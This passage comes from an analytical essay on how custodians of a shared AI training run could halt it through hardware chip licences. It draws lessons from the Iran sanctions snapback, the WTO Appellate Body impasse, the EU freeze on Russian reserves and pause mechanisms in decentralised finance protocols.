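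A Council president can't stop a valid snapback by refusing to hold a vote, because under the resolution the sanctions return if the Council fails, for any reason, to adopt a draft keeping them lifted. The other members therefore had to treat the American notification as void, and the sanctions stayed lifted for another five years. The members could do this because governments carry out UN sanctions, and no machine would impose them if governments didn't.

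### The European trigger of 2025

The three European countries that had rejected the American attempt used the clause themselves on 28 August 2025. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October, and nobody could restore the sanctions this way after that. The process took 30 days, so it had to start by about 18 September.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

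The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. But the default still determined the outcome. Suppose the same 15 governments, with the same opinions, had voted on restoring the sanctions instead of continuing the relief. The nine that opposed the relief would have had just enough votes to pass the resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it, and the relief would have stayed in place.

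On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, to 18 April 2026. That draft failed by the same margin, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, considers that the sanctions came back into force on 27 September.

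Russia's ambassador told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia argues, according to Security Council Report (2025), that the Europeans skipped the nuclear deal's steps for settling disputes. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification. The wording favours Britain on this point, since the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures, and the notification alone starts the 30 days. Russia and China also maintain that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025.

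### Sanctions without a working committee

The snapback removed the veto over restoring the sanctions but left other vetoes in place. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions approves its reports by consensus. In April 2026 Russia and China apparently rejected every expert the Secretariat had proposed to help monitor the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee still had neither a chair nor a panel of experts in September.

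On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. It had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Britain acknowledges that the panel can no longer operate but insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

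The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Security Council, so that Russia and China would have no veto over it. A group of countries including the United States, Britain, France and Germany set up a similar team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions there in March 2024.

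The argument has also spread to unrelated business. Security Council Report links it to the Council's failure to agree on committee chairs, and to Russia and China blocking the whole programme of work at the start of March 2026.

Designers of a shared training run could repeat the mistake in the snapback's design by letting one custodian halt the run but requiring everyone's agreement to appoint the inspectors who check that the chips have stopped. A host that disliked the halt could then keep the inspectors' posts empty.

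### A court with no judges

The WTO settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel gives a ruling, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats with four-year terms. Three Appellate Body members hear each appeal. Filling a seat requires consensus among the WTO's more than 160 members.

The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017, complaining that its judges had gone beyond their powers. No vote was needed to close the body, because the judges' terms ran out one by one, and since 11 December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal. In EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026), the European Union says that guaranteed access to a binding two-stage process ended that day.

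The appointments therefore work much like an expiring licence that every custodian must sign, except that each lasts four years instead of a few days. The judges' terms ended at different times, so the other members had more than two years of warning before appeals stopped.

An absent member doesn't block an appointment, however, because WTO rules treat consensus as reached if nobody present at the meeting formally objects. Missing a meeting therefore can't cause the kind of accidental lapse that makes a unanimous chip licence impractical. But the same rule would be dangerous on a seized cluster, because the host could cut off a custodian that wanted to object.

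On 24 October 2025, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, the 91st time it had refused (Knolle, 2025, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*). The 98th refusal came on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *Trade*), when appeals had been impossible for six and a half years. The United States can easily keep refusing, since its delegate only has to object again at the next meeting.

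The stop has also weakened a rule meant to make rulings hard to block. Under this rule, called negative consensus, the WTO adopts a panel's ruling unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. In the notation for licences, this corresponds to c = 1, because one supporter is enough. But the rule applies only if nobody appeals first, a condition that also appears in the arrangements for one dispute in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). A government that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling unadopted. By withholding its consent to appointments, the United States has in effect given every other member a veto over rulings against that member.

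In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and other WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to take appeals to a group of arbitrators under an existing WTO provision on arbitration. The United States couldn't block the arrangement because it needed only the consent of those who joined. But it doesn't help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

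### Sanctions that expire every six months

The European Union's sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 member states agree to renew them every six months, so c is 27 and h is 1. Until December 2025, the same rule also applied to the freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves in Europe, worth about $247 billion.

A lapse would release the money to Russia, so stopping was the outcome most members feared. With a dangerous training run, by contrast, stopping is supposed to be the safe outcome. An expiring permission makes whatever follows its expiry the default, so designers have to be confident that they prefer that default.

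No member had let the sanctions lapse, but a refusal to renew them was becoming a more serious threat. On 3 December 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed lending Ukraine €90 billion over two years, backed by the frozen assets. Such a loan is risky if any one of 27 governments can release the assets at the next renewal. According to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025), an early draft of an American-backed peace plan would have unfrozen the money. Russia needed only one member state to refuse renewal for the assets to be released.

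The other governments turned to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the treaty on the EU's functioning. It allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, generally at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. On 11 December ambassadors approved the plan by what they called a "very clear majority", and the regulation followed the next day. The European Union describes the ban on transferring the assets as temporary, but it doesn't expire every six months. It also stays in force even if the ordinary sanctions lapse (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine*, this removed the risk that a member would free the money by voting against renewal.

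A single state can still end the other sanctions by refusing to renew them, because the majority removed that power only where it had the most to lose.

The EU governments used another procedure with a lower threshold to reach the same assets, so they didn't have to amend the unanimity rule, which would itself have required unanimity. Lowering a chip licence's threshold through a firmware update would have a similar effect, but it would change the rule itself. A custodian relying on a veto over a training run would therefore need to check every other way the project could authorise the same work, including emergency powers.

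### How the stops compare

| | Iran snapback | WTO appointments | EU freeze on Russian reserves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often did members use the stop? | Two attempts, one successful | At least 98 refusals of the joint proposal, all by one member | Never, though a refusal was a live threat |
| How long did it last? | Since 27 September 2025 | Since December 2019 | No lapse |
| Did the others find a way round? | In 2020 they ignored it; since 2025 Russia and China have refused to recognise it and blocked monitoring | Partly, through arbitration among willing members | Yes, before anyone used it |
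| Was the trigger contested? | Yes, both times | Members object to the refusals but accept that they block appointments | No member had pulled it |

Three cases are too few to estimate how often a custodian would halt a training run, but they show why a halt by one member can last a long time. Filling the Appellate Body's seats requires US consent, and lifting the restored sanctions on Iran requires a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. In both cases, a restart needs the consent of the members that wanted the stop. The same would be true of a shared training run if one custodian could halt it and all had to agree to resume.

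The ways of getting around a stop differ more. In 2020, 13 of the 15 Security Council members ignored it together, and that worked. In 2025, Russia and China could obstruct the sanctions but couldn't persuade most of the Council that the snapback had never happened. At the WTO, the willing members set up a new arrangement without the objector. The EU acted pre-emptively, adopting the new regulation only nine days after the loan proposal.

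### Chips don't argue about the trigger

Enforcing a stop in hardware would make it much harder to ignore. If five custodians all had to sign each licence and one refused, the other four could declare the refusal illegal, but the chips would still need the fifth signature.

The chips could therefore also give a former member more power than the treaty does. Suppose the United States held one of the five keys and then withdrew, as it did from the Iran deal. Even if its partners all agreed that it had lost its right to stop the run, the chips would still require its signature, because they check keys, not treaty membership. Replacing the list of keys would also require the departing country's signature, the same obstacle the partners face in expelling a seizing host.

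Resolution 2231 could leave the question of withdrawal open because governments could argue about it later. A chip licence has to settle it in advance, because the chips will enforce some rule from the day a member leaves. Its designers could require a country to approve the replacement of its key before its withdrawal takes effect, but a government leaving in anger might refuse.

Hardware wouldn't prevent every way round a veto. The EU's approach would work against a chip licence if another set of keys could authorise the same machines. The WTO's approach would work if the partners had unlicensed chips and a readable checkpoint, because they could finish the training without the objector. A custodian's veto over the original cluster would then delay training only until its partners had set up another one.

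### Fewer members and less time

A shared run would have far fewer members than the WTO, and so fewer possible objectors. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing at some point, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 81 per cent with 166 members, 24 per cent with 27 and 5 per cent with five.

But some governments object more often than others. The United States, which has blocked the Appellate Body, would also be the dominant member under MacAskill's plan. Russia and China, which have kept the Iran sanctions committee from working, would be obvious candidates for any project that tried to include every major AI power. A small group of such governments could face more refusals than a large group of less powerful ones.

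Delay would also cost the members of a shared run much more than it costs the WTO's other members, who can keep trading without an appeal court, though less securely. At the rental price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for the six and a half years between December 2019 and June 2026 would waste about $17 billion, enough to pay for 26 training runs of 90 days each. The partners would almost certainly give in to the objector, buy it off or find a way round it long before then.

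The timetables in these rules are also too slow for a training run. The snapback leaves 30 days between the complaint and the stop. That gives diplomats time to negotiate, but a 90-day run could finish a third of its training in that time. The EU's six months between renewals would be longer than the whole run.

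## Can the costs be cut while keeping the stop easy?

A lone refusal is expensive under a unanimous rule mainly because it has no time limit. The chips sit idle until the missing custodian signs, whether it is holding out because it found a danger, lost its key or wants a concession. Designers could let one custodian stop the run for a few days but require more custodians to extend the halt. They could also limit the number of these short halts, make custodians explain them, or let the number of signatures needed for a restart fall while the chips are idle. No AI project does any of this yet, but financial programs on blockchains have run under similar rules for years.

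### Programs with a pause button

In decentralised finance, people lend, exchange and invest money through programs that run on a blockchain. Token holders, rather than a company, often vote on changes to a program. A vote takes days, but a thief who finds a flaw may be able to steal funds in one transaction. Many projects therefore give a small group keys that can pause part of the program immediately.

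The lending program Compound added a pause of this kind in 2019. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) explains that Compound was about to delay all changes by its administrators for at least two days, so that users who objected could withdraw their money first. The delay would also have slowed honest administrators who discovered a serious bug. Compound therefore created a "pause guardian" that could stop and restart four functions without waiting.

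Restarting Compound is apparently as easy as stopping it. Under the current rules in Compound's *Governance*, either the guardian or the token-holders' voting system can call the pause function, which switches five types of operation on or off. The rules set no higher threshold for switching them back on. Token-holders choose the guardian and pay for its upkeep. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) sets out a plan, which token-holders approved, to pay seven key-holders $1,500 a month each and hold a fire drill every quarter.

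Other projects do make restarting harder. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* allows a single key to pause a market, for speed, but recommends a group of signers for the restart. Euler also separates the two powers. After a false alarm, the holders of the restart power return the program to its earlier state and change nothing else.

Some developers think one key is too few even for a pause. A contributor to the forum thread *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* would require two, because someone could time a pause to hurt a particular user. A custodian could similarly hurt a partner in a shared training run by refusing to let it continue just before the partner's turn to test the model.

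### A pause that ends by itself

Lido, the organisation that controlled more than a third of Ethereum's confirming machines in 2023, requires more signers for longer halts. Any one member of a security committee can stop new deposits, so a single honest member can protect customers even if most of the others are colluding. Under the GateSeal rules in Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, three of six signers could pause withdrawals, and the pause ended automatically after 11 days. Under Lido's *LIP-28*, five of the same six people could make that pause indefinite, but only during a formal dispute over the project's governance. Ending an indefinite pause required a vote of the token-holders.

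Each GateSeal worked only once and expired after about a year if unused. Either way, the committee then could not pause anything until the token-holders voted to install a new one. The research firm Four Pillars points out that if a committee paused two of eight programs, it could not pause the other six later, even if the attack spread.

In 2026 Lido deployed a replacement, CircuitBreaker. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee can pause each program once, for 21 days, and only a token-holder vote can let it pause that program again. CircuitBreaker cannot end a pause early. Each committee must also send a test message at least once a year or lose its power to pause. A custodian of a shared run could send similar messages to prove that its key still works, but it would lose its power to halt the run if it failed to send them.

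The 21 days come from a calculation in the proposal, *CircuitBreaker*. A token-holder vote takes five days and may need repeating, a compulsory delay adds four more, and the remaining seven give people time to investigate and prepare. The first GateSeal, described in *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, paused withdrawals for only six days. Lido has therefore lengthened its temporary halt as its procedure for reaching a lasting decision has slowed.

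Nobody triggered a GateSeal in its first three years. This is mildly reassuring about frivolous halts, but Lido's token-holders chose the signers, who have less reason to blackmail one another than rival governments do. The lack of use also means the mechanism has never faced a real attack.

When a GateSeal pause runs out, the program restarts without anyone's approval. Locked chips can't safely work this way, because a host that seized them could resume training without any keys just by waiting. A temporary halt on a shared run therefore has to end with a new licence, even if that licence needs fewer signatures than usual.

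### Fast pauses and late ones

The largest study of these powers is by Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 interventions:

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average containment success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed group of key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
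| A committee with a defined mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A general vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times support giving the first halt to a small group. The success rates don't show that slower groups are better at stopping attacks, because the groups dealt with different cases. For instance, two of the five general votes were about recovering money that someone else had already frozen. In one case, in May 2025, a few operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million that a thief had taken from the exchange Cetus, and a much larger group then voted, with 90.9 per cent support, to authorise its recovery.

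The power to pause doesn't help if nobody notices the attack in time. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks up to April 2022, 87 of 183 victims had a pause function. Only 51 of those 87 used it within 48 hours, and only one used it within the first hour.

If the power to pause itself expires, it may be gone when it is needed, as happened in the November 2025 theft from the exchange program Balancer. Balancer's team could pause each pool of money only for a limited period, so that users would eventually not have to trust the team. According to ForkLog, the main losses were in older pools whose period had ended, while an automatic system paused the newer ones before thieves could empty them. All the emergency measures together saved or recovered 38 per cent, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

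Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the program has passed specific security tests. Expiry on a fixed date would be especially bad for an AI run, because the model is usually most capable near the end of training. If the custodians' halt power expired on day 60 of a 90-day run, they would be without it for the last 30 days, when they were most likely to need it.

Even a quick stop can be incomplete. After the Balancer theft, Sonic Labs froze suspected attackers' accounts on its own blockchain within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief had another way to authorise payments, and 78.5 per cent of the money was lost. Similarly, locks on chips can stop training on the cluster while a copied checkpoint is already running elsewhere.

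Broad stops also hurt bystanders. When the operators of BNB Chain halted the whole blockchain in October 2022 to contain a theft, they interrupted everyone else's transactions too. Elem and Talmon found that interventions against particular accounts or functions were no less successful on average (43.5 per cent) than interventions against whole programs or networks (40.4 per cent). For a shared run, this favours licences that cover only the training run. But Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline ruleset, which would keep the chips usable for other work, to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

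### Seven custodians and a three-day wait

Suppose seven custodians share control of a training run on chips that accept two kinds of licence, each lasting seven days. One kind needs all seven signatures and works immediately. The other needs only five, but the chips accept it only after they have been idle for three days.

If one custodian refuses every time, the chips sit idle for three days, run for seven on the others' signatures, and then sit idle again, so availability is 70 per cent. The effect is the same if two refuse every time, because the remaining five are still enough. If three refuse, the remaining four are too few for either licence, and the run stops until one of the three agrees to sign.

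| | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Seven at once, or five after three days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest delay before a halt takes effect | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Refusals that stop the run | 4 | 1 | 1 for three days, 3 indefinitely |
| Running time with one persistent refuser | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Keys a host needs to run without a break | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Keys a host needs to run after waiting | 4 | 7 | 5 |
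| Keys a host needs to block the others for good | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The graded rule works like a 5-of-7 rule with a three-day veto for each custodian. Two hostile members can slow the run but can't end it, and losing two keys no longer stops it permanently. If one custodian disappears for ten days just as a licence runs out, the chips are idle for three days, rather than ten under the 7-of-7 rule. The graded rule doesn't help with a one-day absence, because the missing custodian is back before the wait is over.

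The veto also gives the other custodians time to check an alarm. Suppose each custodian has a 70 per cent chance of spotting a real danger, as in the earlier example. Under a plain 5-of-7 rule, which takes three refusals to stop the run, 2.9 per cent of dangerous runs would continue after one review. Under the graded rule, one alarm pauses the run for up to three days while the others look again. If their second look is as good as the first and independent of it, the chance that a dangerous run continues falls to about 0.03 per cent. The improvement would be smaller in practice, since custodians who overlooked a danger once may overlook it again for the same reason. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per custodian, a safe run would lose up to three days after 6.8 per cent of reviews.

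These savings weaken the partners' protection against a takeover. A host with five keys could never run its chips under the 7-of-7 rule while the locks held, but under the graded rule it would only have to wait. If finishing the model took 40 days of computing, the host would need up to 58 days, including six three-day waits. The delay would help the partners only if they could use it to get the machines back or destroy enough keys.

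Changes to the rule need the same care. If any five custodians could also rewrite the list of keys after three idle days, they could expel a seizing host that held one or two keys, but they could also expel two honest objectors and so end their veto after three days. Requiring six signatures for such changes would protect two objectors, though not one alone. It would also let a host with two keys block its own removal.

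### Who keeps the time?

The example needs a clock that the host can't alter. Lido's programs take the time from the Ethereum blockchain, which many independent machines maintain. A chip in a seized building may have only its own clock. The host could slow that clock to make its licence last longer, or speed it up to shorten the three-day wait, so the chip has to resist both.

As designed, Petrie's security blocks couldn't enforce the wait, because they count operations and an idle chip performs none. Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processor has an onboard clock, but it would need a battery to keep running when the host cut the power. If the battery failed, the safe response would be to restart the wait, and the partners would lose up to three more days.

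Even a perfect clock leaves a loophole if each chip measures its own idle time. Five custodians could divide the cluster into ten groups and license them on different days, so that three groups were always waiting and seven were always running. By moving the model between groups, they could keep training at up to 70 per cent of normal speed, so the lone custodian's halt would only slow training. With 43 per cent more chips, they could train at normal speed.

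A calendar shared by all the chips would close this loophole. In every ten-day cycle, the chips might require seven signatures on the first three days and five on the remaining days. All of them would then stop together if one custodian refused. A custodian that discovered a danger on the fourth day would have to wait seven days for the next cycle, which is no longer than it might already have to wait for a licence to expire.

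### When three days are too short

Three days may not be enough to investigate. One of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted 11 days and another lasted two weeks, even though one company made all the decisions. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* gives Lido's earlier formula, which set the pause at one day more than twice the time needed for a vote. If seven governments could reach a decision in five days, the same formula would give them an 11-day pause.

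A longer wait makes persistent refusal more damaging. With a licence of L days and a wait of W days, a lone refuser reduces availability to L/(L + W). For a seven-day licence, raising the wait from three days to 11 lowers availability from 70 to 39 per cent. The custodians could restore 70 per cent by making licences last about 26 days, but anyone who noticed a danger just after a renewal would then have to wait almost four weeks for the chips to stop. Lengthening the licence therefore shifts the burden of a thorough investigation from the partners who want to continue to whoever wants the next halt.

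### Limiting repeated refusals

Under the seven-custodian rule, a custodian can refuse repeatedly without penalty. In a run that needs 90 days of computing, one custodian could sign the first licence and refuse the other 12. The run would then take 126 days, and the idle time would cost about $259 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The threat of that delay would give a government a strong bargaining position even if it had found no danger.

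Designers could let each custodian halt a run alone only once, much as CircuitBreaker gives a committee one pause per program. When five custodians ended a three-day wait, the chips would record whose signatures were missing. The chips would then let the run continue without those custodians, as long as at least five others signed. Two hostile members acting at different times could then waste six days instead of 36. This would require the chips to check separate signatures instead of a threshold signature.

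The limit shifts the burden to a custodian that raises an alarm too early. The custodian might stop the run in the second week over a test result that turns out to be harmless, then need two allies to stop it again when it finds something worse in the tenth. An enemy could plant false evidence early to use up the honest members' halts. Lido lets a vote restore the power, and the other custodians could likewise vote to restore it for a member whose alarm had been reasonable.

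A limit also helps a host that is willing to wait. A host with five keys would wait three days once, the chips would mark the two missing custodians' halts as used, and the host could then run without further breaks, finishing its 40 days of computing in 43 days instead of 58. The custodians could avoid this by suspending the limit after a seizure, but the chips can't reliably detect one.

### Asking for reasons

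The custodians could also require a member to explain its refusal within a day or so. Chips can't judge an explanation, so an inspector would need an extra key to shorten the wait if no explanation arrived. This would give the inspector some power over the run, and a custodian could still satisfy the rule with an absurd reason.

Clear criteria would make bad reasons for refusing easier to recognise. Elem and Talmon advised the members of another blockchain project, GnosisDAO, to publish thresholds for intervention before any incident and to combine them in a weighted score. The custodians could also agree in advance on which test results or signs of theft justify a halt, and treat a refusal on other grounds with more suspicion. But the list might not include a new kind of danger, so a refusal outside the criteria should still stop the chips for the full three days.

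The duty to explain a halt in writing is hardest on governments with secret evidence, which have the best case for acting alone. Under the seven-custodian rule, such a government would need only two allies for an indefinite halt, so it could show them the evidence privately during the wait without telling everyone. The duty would also prevent governments from halting a run quietly and blaming a server fault.

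### Letting the threshold fall in steps

The drop from seven signatures to five could happen more gradually. The chips might accept six signatures after three days, five after seven days and four after fourteen. Each additional objector would then lengthen the stop:

| Custodians who refuse | Wait before the others can restart | Running time if they keep refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 days | 70% |
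| 2 | 7 days | 50% |
| 3 | 14 days | 33% |
| 4 or more | No restart | 0% |

Under this schedule, two custodians with a serious warning can pause the run for a week, and three can pause it for two weeks. Under the simpler rule, two custodians can pause it no longer than one can, but three can stop it permanently.

The lowest step determines what happens when one side is willing to wait. If the threshold eventually falls to four of seven, stopping the run permanently takes four refusals, as under a symmetric rule. A host with four keys could also run a third of the time and finish 40 days of computing in 124 days. If the threshold never falls below five, that host can't run at all while the locks hold, but any three custodians can end the project by refusing to sign.
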